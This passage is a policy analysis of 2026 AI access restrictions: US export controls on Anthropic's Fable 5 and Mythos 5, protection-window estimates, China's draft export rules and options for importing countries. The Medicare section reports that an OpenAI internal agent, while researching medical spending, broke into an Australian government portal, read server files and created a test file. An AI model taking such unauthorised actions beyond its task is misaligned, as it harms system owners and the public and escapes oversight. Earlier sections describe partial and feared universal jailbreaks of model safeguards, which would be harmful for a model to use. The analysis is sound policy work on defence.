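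Anthropic also says that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. Because the figure covers only one technique, it is weak evidence that the classifier would block new ones. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. But the public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict from Anthropic, whose own product was under review.

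Kessler gave the government's side at the July hearing, where a Democratic member asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler neither confirmed nor denied the complaint, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Commerce Department makes such assessments at CAISI. According to Axios, the administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic, by contrast, says that it received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details.

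Outsiders can't compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's tests without seeing it. But some of the best support for the government's position comes from Anthropic. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. The government had heard of a partial bypass within three days of the launch, so it had some reason to fear a worse one.

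That is an argument for pausing Fable 5 until someone had checked the safeguards, but a weaker one for a rule based on nationality, because a bypass works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The order's terms still allowed Americans to use the model, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users.

### A staged release and an unpublished test

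On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It shared the partners' names with the government and expected a wider release within weeks. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but the description fits OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6.

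In this case the developer only had to know who its first customers were, and no customer lost a product it had already built into its work. But the arrangement depended on separate private talks for each model, and Axios reported that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

Such cooperation may also not be fully voluntary. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. That order disclaims any licensing power for its own framework but does not change export law, so a developer that declines to take part risks a letter like Anthropic's.

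The administration finished the framework in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary test of advanced American models' hacking abilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

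Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. A hospital or a foreign government can't judge what a passed test is worth if it doesn't know who ran the test, what would count as failure or what would happen next.

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, though outsiders can't confirm this without the text. Such an exemption would leave out the models for which testing before release is most valuable, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The June order wouldn't let the government block publication of such a model, but a test could still warn defenders about its capabilities before release.

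CAISI, which does much of the testing, has meanwhile become weaker, or at least less independent. In October it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its model safety reports. Some observers hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money, while others fear that the White House will soften or suppress its findings.

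Since October, the administration's new measures for developers have dealt more with how they control their own systems than with who may use them. CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In early December, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. They are to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps address runaway agents, but they depend on companies complying voluntarily.

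### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws

The June order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, checks them, and helps decide which to repair first. It is separate from the testing framework and does not test or restrict AI models. The White House (2026) announced it in July as a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA, the Department of War and private companies.

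AI models have made such a service more useful because they can report flaws much faster than people can sort them. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how the software screens reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to CISA's existing system for working with vendors. According to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*, officials said advanced models, including Mythos, would also look for flaws through the programme.

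The programme still depends on vendors to repair flaws. Participation is voluntary, and The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* found no sign that the government could force any company to fix anything. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations set priorities. Their assessment seems fair, but Gold Eagle has one advantage over any access restriction, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever country's model the attacker uses.

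### Was the June order worth its cost?

Restricting a model allows more time for repairs but takes away a tool for making them. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on who had access to each version of the model, so it helps to judge Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately.

Judging by the evidence in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little if Anthropic's tests are right, because they could find the same flaws with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The order would have denied them much more if somebody had been about to discover a universal jailbreak, because a jailbroken Fable 5 would have given any customer something close to Mythos 5. Nobody had reported such a jailbreak by 30 June, but few people could look for one after 12 June.

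Suppose there was a 2% chance that attackers would have found a universal jailbreak during those 19 days. The pause was then worthwhile only if the resulting harm would have been more than 50 times the losses from the pause (1 / 0.02 = 50). At a 10% chance, the harm would have had to be more than ten times those losses. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published an estimate of this chance. The calculation also overstates the order's benefit, because attackers might have found the same jailbreak after Fable 5 came back.

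The order looks harder to justify for Mythos 5. Only vetted partners had the model, so withdrawing it denied attackers little unless one of them had broken into a partner's account or worked for a partner. Defenders lost their best tool for 14 days, and those outside the approved list lost it for longer. The security experts who protested in June had their strongest case here. Their objection is weaker for Fable 5, because if older models could find the same flaws, defenders could use those models too. Mythos 5 would be harder to replace if it was as far ahead as Anthropic claims.

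The 19 days of controls did little to protect the country's networks. During that time, Anthropic and the government mainly repaired the model's own safeguards. Gold Eagle, which was supposed to speed up the repair of everything else, opened in mid-July, after the controls had ended. A government that restricts a model to gain time for repairs should have the repair programme ready first.

A staged release, like the one on the day of the partial relief, would have served the same purpose with less disruption. Vetted defenders would have kept the stronger version while Anthropic improved the filter on the public one, and the company would have needed a list of organisations instead of every user's nationality. A staged release would still have protected mainly the organisations on the list. A large bank can repair its most exposed systems in a few weeks, but flaws elsewhere can stay open for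 years, as happened with Log4j.

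## Estimating how long a restriction keeps attackers behind

Flaws that stay open for years will outlast any restriction on AI models. For other flaws, it matters whether defenders can repair them before attackers get an equally capable model. An official can roughly estimate this by working out how long the restriction may keep attackers behind and how many systems defenders could repair in that time.

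### What closes the window

Any of five events can end the delay that a restriction imposes on attackers. A rival company may release an equally capable model, or a developer may publish the weights of one. Someone may also copy the restricted model through its outputs, steal its weights, or get into an account that has permission to use it.

A rival developer can catch up within weeks. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the score that Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached in April on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so attackers did not automatically gain Mythos Preview's capabilities. But a rule that restricted only Anthropic would have denied them much less in May than in April.

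Attackers already use open-weight models. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson.

Distillation lets a rival copy a model by training on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor. A distilled copy may be weaker than the original, and a strict access restriction makes copying harder because the copier can learn only from the answers it can get.

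Stolen weights are more dangerous, because the thief gets the exact model and can remove its safeguards. Theft is also hard to plan for, because a competent thief keeps quiet and the government may go on relying on a restriction that no longer keeps attackers behind. Weights can spread quickly. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody leaked them on a public forum.

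Accounts are probably the easiest target. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used it. A programme for vetted defenders has fewer accounts to watch, but each gives access to a model with weaker safeguards, and the number of accounts grows as more hospitals and utilities join. The developer can close a misused account once it notices the problem.

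The window ends when the first of these events happens, so it is likely to be shorter than an estimate based on any one event. In an invented example, the chances of each event happening within 120 days are 20% for a rival's model, 50% for an open-weight release, 20% for copying, 5% for theft and 20% for a misused account. If the events are independent, the chance that the window lasts 120 days is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 24%. An official who considered only open-weight releases would estimate that chance at 50%. The events are actually linked, since copying can help a rival finish its model sooner.

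A restriction can keep some attackers behind for longer than others. A spy agency that steals the weights has the model at once, while a criminal gang may have to wait until somebody publishes an equivalent. It therefore makes sense to estimate the delay separately for each kind of attacker the government worries about.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

An open-weight release reaches the most attackers and is the easiest of the five events to measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4 months. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index and compares when closed and open models reached the same level. Much of that index is unrelated to breaking into computers.

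UK AISI measured the lag on cyber tasks alone, and in July it estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. This estimate is closer to what an official needs to know, but it covers only two models, and a difference of three months greatly affects how much defenders can repair.

A newer figure falls at the short end of that range. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber work among those it evaluated, and was about four months behind the American frontier.

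In Anthropic's tests, which EconoTimes also reports, GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview. On the ExploitBench benchmark, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

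Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April and kept it out of general release. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that came close to it on these tests, so the restriction held for roughly four to five months against attackers who had to wait for open weights. Anthropic had introduced the stronger Mythos 5 in the meantime. This is only one case, and the next lag may well be different. If open models match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027, as Peter Haigh of the British NCSC expects, they will have lagged it by 4 to 16 months.

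### Why a gap on tests can mislead

A four-month lead on a benchmark may give a country less than four months of safety. Someone who runs an open model can retrain it for attacks and try as often as they like, with no developer watching. A somewhat weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to them than the best model with safeguards. For the many networks that still have old, well-known weaknesses, the lead may provide no safety at all, because attackers can already break in with the models they have.

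The gap can also be wider than it looks. Developers can train a model for the public benchmarks, so it may do worse on a target it has never seen. Attackers also need expensive hardware to run a very large model, and they must connect it to hacking tools before it can do much. A criminal group may need weeks or months after the weights become available to make good use of them.

A restriction imposed after a closed model appears also protects for less time than the full lag, because the lag is counted from the day the model appeared. If a government restricts a model that has been on sale for two months, only two months of a four-month lag remain. Developers can lengthen the protection window by giving defenders the model before announcing it.

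### From days to repaired systems

A simple formula turns the length of the window into a share of repaired systems. Let W be the window in days, d the time defenders need to find and fix a flaw, and h the time in which half of the remaining systems install the fix. When the window closes, the repaired share is:

1 − 2^(−(W − d)/h)

If W is shorter than d, the share is zero, because there is no fix to install yet.

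For example, if d is 30 days and h is 45 days, a 120-day window leaves 90 days for installation. Half of the systems install the fix in the first 45 days and half of the rest in the next 45, so 75% have it by the end of the window.

That result assumes that everyone who writes fixes has the model from the start. Suppose instead that 40% of systems depend on foreign maintainers who get the model 60 days later. These systems effectively have a 60-day window, and only 37% of them have the fix when it closes. The overall share falls to 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 37%, or about 60%.

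The table shows how these figures change with the length of the window. The last column doubles h to 90 days and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Window | Maintainers have the model from day one | Maintainers get it 60 days late | All systems (60/40 mix) | All systems, if h is 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 37% | 0% | 22% | 12% |
| 120 days | 75% | 37% | 60% | 38% |
| 210 days | 94% | 84% | 90% | 69% |

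The rows for 120 and 210 days correspond roughly to the 4 and 7 months that UK AISI measured. If planners expect attackers to stay behind for 7 months but the attackers catch up in 4, 40% of systems would be exposed instead of 10%.

Under the original assumptions, giving the foreign maintainers the model on day one would raise the 120-day total from 60% to 75%. With the delay in place, the window would have to last about a month longer for the total to reach 75%. Officials have much more control over the delay than over the window, which depends partly on when companies such as Z.ai publish their next models.

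Slow installation is even more harmful than late access. If h is 90 days, only half of the systems are repaired within a 120-day window, even when every maintainer has the model from the start. Funding hospitals that can't take their machines offline to install a fix may therefore provide more protection than a stricter access rule would.

It is also a mistake to put an average window into the formula. If the window is equally likely to last 60 or 180 days, the average is 120 days, which suggests that defenders will repair 60% of systems. But they would repair 22% in 60 days and 84% in 180 days, which averages 53%. The average window gives too high an estimate because shortening the window from 120 to 60 days lowers the share repaired by 38 percentage points, while lengthening it to 180 days raises the share by only 24.

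Under these assumptions, the 19 days of controls on Fable 5 would have been too short for a single fix.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It follows one flaw at a time. A capable model may report hundreds at once, and a few volunteers can't fix them all in 30 days.
- It assumes that defenders look for the flaws that attackers will later find.
- A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so systems without the fix can become less safe while the window is still open.
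- It assumes that every system installs the fix eventually. Some copies of Log4j may stay vulnerable for a decade or more.
- It counts a hospital's main database and a forgotten test machine as one system each.

Attackers also need only one way in. If an organisation runs five systems and each independently has a 75% chance of having the fix, the chance that all five have it is only 24%. The formula is useful for comparing restrictions, but it is poor at predicting how many break-ins will follow.

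### China's draft export controls

Much of the open-model lag depends on what Chinese developers publish, and their government may soon have more say in that. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. According to the Beijing law firm JT&N's analysis of the detailed annex, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), 6 of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and 17 would require a licence.

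The prohibitions cover AI-assisted network attacks and technology that uses AI to generate or alter malicious code. They also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese law, and agents for especially sensitive settings such as defence and central government systems. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence rather than being prohibited, presumably because defenders depend on it too.

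The draft would also require a licence for the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and training methods. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

Accounts differ on how these conditions fit together. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a model would need a licence if it had been trained on "important data" (a less sensitive class than core data) and also met the size or ranking condition. JT&N treat training on important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions, for example where such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several safety conditions.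 The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), which spent three days on the draft, also treats the three conditions as alternatives, independent of the training data. These close readings of the annex are more reliable than a news report from the first day. They also make the rule much broader, because a large model could need a licence even if it was trained without any important data.

No released Chinese model seems to have reached the computing threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest have used about a fifth of it. Four Chinese models exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could stay under that limit by building a slightly smaller model.

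The top-ten condition is much harder to predict, because the draft does not say which ranking counts. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a special skill, its number of users, its safety or the efficiency of its training. This matters for GLM-5.3, the open model that did best on CAISI's cyber tests. Z.ai has no model above 2 trillion parameters, so GLM-5.3 would fall below the size limit and might need a licence only because of its place in some ranking or its skill at finding flaws.

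Whether a developer would need a licence also depends on how it offers the model abroad. The ministry explained this in answers to the press, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How a Chinese developer offers a restricted model abroad | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Online, through a website, an app or a link to another program | Nothing under these controls |
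| As a reduced version that runs on the user's own device | Nothing under these controls |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
| By giving the weights to a foreign customer | A licence |
| By publishing the weights for everyone | An automatic licence; nothing for technology that is already public |

The Chinese draft would control the transfer of the technology but not its online use, which avoids the problem of checking every user's nationality. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models online.

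The draft protects against attackers much less well because of how it treats open models. The ministry says it wants to support open-source AI and that exporters with an automatic licence could go ahead almost as soon as they had filed the paperwork. Such a licence would cause almost no delay, though it would give Beijing advance notice of a release and a procedure it could later tighten. The American testing framework reportedly exempts open-weight models as well, so neither supplier country seems ready to delay the releases that most often let attackers catch up.

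The motives behind the draft are also mixed. ChinaTalk divides the entries into those that protect state security and those that protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, and it places the controls on leading models mainly in the second group. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, defended the revision in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) as a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Such a rule may suit a foreign government that wants fewer powerful models in circulation, but Beijing could relax it for commercial reasons without considering anyone's network security.

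The list was still a draft in mid-November, after public comments closed on the 15th. But one part already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring any listed technology, even if the transfer was already under way (National Law Review, *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls*, 2026). Registration doesn't seem to hold companies up for long. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models openly and licensed them abroad, according to a state broadcaster's account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

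For now, the draft rules might even shorten the time attackers stay behind. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would stay outside the controls.

### Developers remove offensive skills

Some Chinese developers have gone further than the draft would require. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from all three companies are weaker at attack and better at defence.

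They link these changes to the government's proposal, and the timing fits. The draft is unclear about when a general model that can write exploits counts as prohibited malicious-code technology, so a cautious company might remove that ability to be safe. But the proposal can't be the only reason. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber skills would become strong enough to do real harm.

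One method is to leave material about cyber attacks out of the training data. For open models, this should work better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user with the weights can often train the refusals away. Adding knowledge that was left out of training is harder, though an attacker with suitable data could try. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that the approach was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but could not remove all the risk. Even without that material, a model that is very good at ordinary programming will have learned a good deal about how programs fail.

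The published accounts don't include test scores for the weakened models, so nobody outside the companies can say how much capability attackers have lost. If the models lost much of their cyber ability, new open models should fall further behind in cyber even while their general lag stays at about four months. Epoch AI's index would then underestimate how long a restriction keeps attackers behind, and an official would need new cyber tests of each important release. The older models are still available, and GLM-5.3 will remain about as good as Mythos Preview was in April.

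### Is a window of a few months worth having?

Critics argue that export controls do little to stop rivals. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, makes this case against American limits on chips. It argues that AI developers work around any single point of control, as DeepSeek did by building a competitive model with limited hardware, and that success depends increasingly on who brings AI into wide use fastest.

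The argument about chips only partly applies to access restrictions. Chip limits are meant to slow a rival's progress for years, but a protection window can be useful even if the rival catches up in four months, as long as defenders use the time. Chatham House also favours some control over who may use powerful models, as one of several layers that allies should run together.

A restriction can also hand the market to foreign rivals, an objection that applies most strongly to a broad withdrawal. A company that lost Fable 5 overnight had good reason to keep an alternative that no American official could switch off, such as a downloadable Chinese model. If many customers make that choice, American developers lose money and the American government loses influence over how people use AI. But some of those customers may find China no more dependable. *How China's proposed AI export controls could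 affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Indian businesses using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba now face uncertainty about future releases.

Restricting only the most dangerous version of a model avoids much of the commercial loss. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations while selling other models to everyone else, and this lost far fewer sales than the withdrawal of Fable 5. The market argument is therefore weak against a narrow restriction, but much stronger against taking a developer's main product off sale.

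In the example with late foreign maintainers, the fifth month of the window raises the share of repaired systems from 60% to 75%, but the eighth raises it only from 90% to 94%. Meanwhile, lost sales probably keep growing, because customers who have rebuilt their systems around a rival's model are slow to come back. A restriction of a few months therefore seems worthwhile if it is narrow and the repair programme is ready on the first day. Unless other suppliers adopt matching controls, the restriction stops protecting anyone once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The order should state in advance which test result would show that this has happened, so that the government can lift the restriction promptly.

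## Protecting a country that builds no frontier models

Most governments, including Australia's, have no frontier developer they could order to restrict a model. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in.

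A country that builds no frontier models can ban a foreign model, set conditions for selling it, impose security duties on the operators of essential services, or obtain strong models for its own defenders.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers used a separate website, the Medicare statistics portal, to look up medical spending totals. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

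The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that the portal's public interface would pass instructions to the server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

No rule on who may use AI inside Australia would have prevented this, because the agent had no Australian user and was not a product sold there. Even if Australia had banned everything OpenAI sells, OpenAI's agent could still have reached the portal from abroad, because the portal was a public website.

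Other measures could have revealed the break-in sooner. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too.

| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of the agent at OpenAI, or of the portal's logs in Australia |
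| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | A legal duty to report within days |
| From the email to the portal going offline on 15 September | 5 days | A direct line between AI developers and government security staff |

Australia could have shortened the longest stage by itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had ordered an inquiry into why government systems missed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undetected without the company's email. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

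OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after it arrived. A named contact whom AI developers could reach would cost almost nothing and avoid most of that delay.

The break-in did limited harm because the portal was separate from Medicare's other systems and held mostly aggregated figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was old, and that the responsible minister afterwards asked for its data to be moved to a better protected government platform. Moving the data a year earlier would have removed this target, but the same agent might then have tried another, since OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

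### Banning a foreign model

Governments usually ban foreign models because they worry about data. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, which in effect banned its app from the market. A few days later Australia told its government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices.

Banning a foreign model from government devices keeps official documents off the developer's servers and stops agencies from depending on a model that a foreign government could switch off. The ban is cheap and fairly easy to check, because network logs show connections to the banned service. The logs won't show whether a supplier passes an agency's text to the same model from its own servers, so officials also have to ask suppliers whether they do this.

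Neither kind of ban does much to stop attackers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and hackers abroad can run them whatever Italy or Australia decides. Banning a model from the whole market gives some protection against domestic misuse, but a determined criminal can disguise his location or download an open model. Hospitals and security companies will obey the ban, so if the model is good at finding software flaws, banning it may weaken the country's defenses while stopping few attackers.

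The case for a market-wide ban to protect networks is therefore weak. A device ban is worth having to keep information confidential, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent break-ins.

### Setting conditions for sale

A government can also require foreign developers to meet safety requirements if they want to sell their models in the country. The European Union has gone furthest with this. Its AI Act sets duties for all developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for developers of the most capable models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

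Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and examine a model, if necessary through outside experts. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. The powers are four months old, too new to have a record of completed cases, so it is not yet known whether the threat of a fine deters developers from breaking the rules.

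The Act has two gaps that matter for network security. First, it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a developer might argue that an internal agent like the one at Medicare is exempt. Second, the Commission can take a model off the European market but cannot make a developer keep selling one when the US government forbids it, so the Act would not have helped a European power company that lost Mythos 5 in June.

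A country's ability to impose conditions of sale depends on how much the developer wants access to its market. Suppose that meeting the rules costs a developer €60 million a year, mostly for tests and staff, and that its profit before that cost is 20% of sales. If it sells €8 billion a year in the EU, it makes €1.6 billion there before paying for compliance, so it will comply, though reluctantly. If it sells €200 million a year in a small country with its own rules, it makes €40 million, which is less than the rules cost, so it has good reason to leave.

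A small country can accept the tests and reports that a developer already produces for a larger market. This works better than copying the EU's 3% fine into its own law, because the developer can avoid the fine by not selling there. If accepting existing tests and reports cuts the developer's extra cost from €60 million to €2 million, the developer has a reason to stay. The country gives up writing its own rules, but that may matter little if its government has few AI experts.

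Australia's market is somewhere in between. On 10 November its government said it would create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The Australian AI Safety Institute would do the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government-commissioned review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

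The regulator would oversee security during development as well as after release, so it could cover an internal agent that the EU's rules might miss. But the government will not introduce the legislation until next year, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report. Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it.

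Reporting is probably the easiest condition to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring it, and it requires much less of them than redesigning a model. Under a three-day limit, the Medicare email would have arrived at least 26 days earlier. But OpenAI would still have taken weeks to notice, and a company that must report what it finds has a reason not to look very hard. The right to independent checks is therefore more useful than the reporting duty, but it is harder to enforce against a company whose computers and staff are in California.

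### Keeping strong models for defenders

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the US order of June, defenders abroad lost tools they were already using. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing to scan energy, water, health and telecoms systems. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia. The figure of 150 may count everyone in the programme, since only a few members seem to have had Mythos 5.

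The shutdown came three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". The EU said the decision showed its need for technological sovereignty, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*, and Canada's leader pointed to the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies.

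President Emmanuel Macron of France appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if it could shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe and the United States would both gain if Europe used the best models, because their financial systems are connected. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have unrestricted access so that they could protect their critical infrastructure.

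Macron's argument has some merit, because customers can turn to Chinese models. Von der Leyen's may be more persuasive to a security official in Washington, because a European bank that hasn't fixed its software vulnerabilities can spread problems to American banks. But her argument supports access for European defenders, not for every European customer.

At the summit, several delegations proposed letting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the best American models for defence. Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The summit ended without an agreement on access. The leaders did commit to sharing data and impartial evaluations of AI models (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). The United States lifted its controls less than two weeks after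 the summit, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and it isn't clear that allied pressure made any difference.

An importing country that wants to avoid a repeat has four remedies, and they differ mostly in how long they take.

| Remedy | Cost | Delay | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | Low: legal work and perhaps a higher price | Weeks to months | Almost complete, because an order from the developer's government overrides the contract |
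| Guarantee from the supplier country | Little money, but probably political concessions | Months or longer, with no certainty of success | On the goodwill of that government and the next one |
| Domestic model | Billions, every year | Years | On foreign chips, and often on foreign cloud services and investors |
| Open-weight model on the country's own machines | Moderate: hardware and skilled staff | Weeks | On foreign developers for newer versions; nobody can withdraw the copy |

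A contract can require a developer to give notice of planned changes, help the government move to another model, and promptly warn a named person of security incidents, though it can't keep a model running if the law of the developer's country forbids it. Services Australia could have used such a warning. But a government can make such a contract only with a developer it buys from, and OpenAI's agent could have broken into the website of an agency that had never been a customer.

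The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, thinks that requiring a developer to run its model in a local data centre may help in negotiations but would not prevent a shutdown. Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two earlier examples of American cut-offs. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. The council considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud hosting unlikely.

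A guarantee from the American government could protect a country in ways a contract cannot. But Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption in June, Clubic reports, and even a close ally can't rely on informal arrangements. Britain lost and then regained early access to new American models without any published rule. In October, the Trump administration reversed an earlier request that American developers withhold new models from UK AISI until release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

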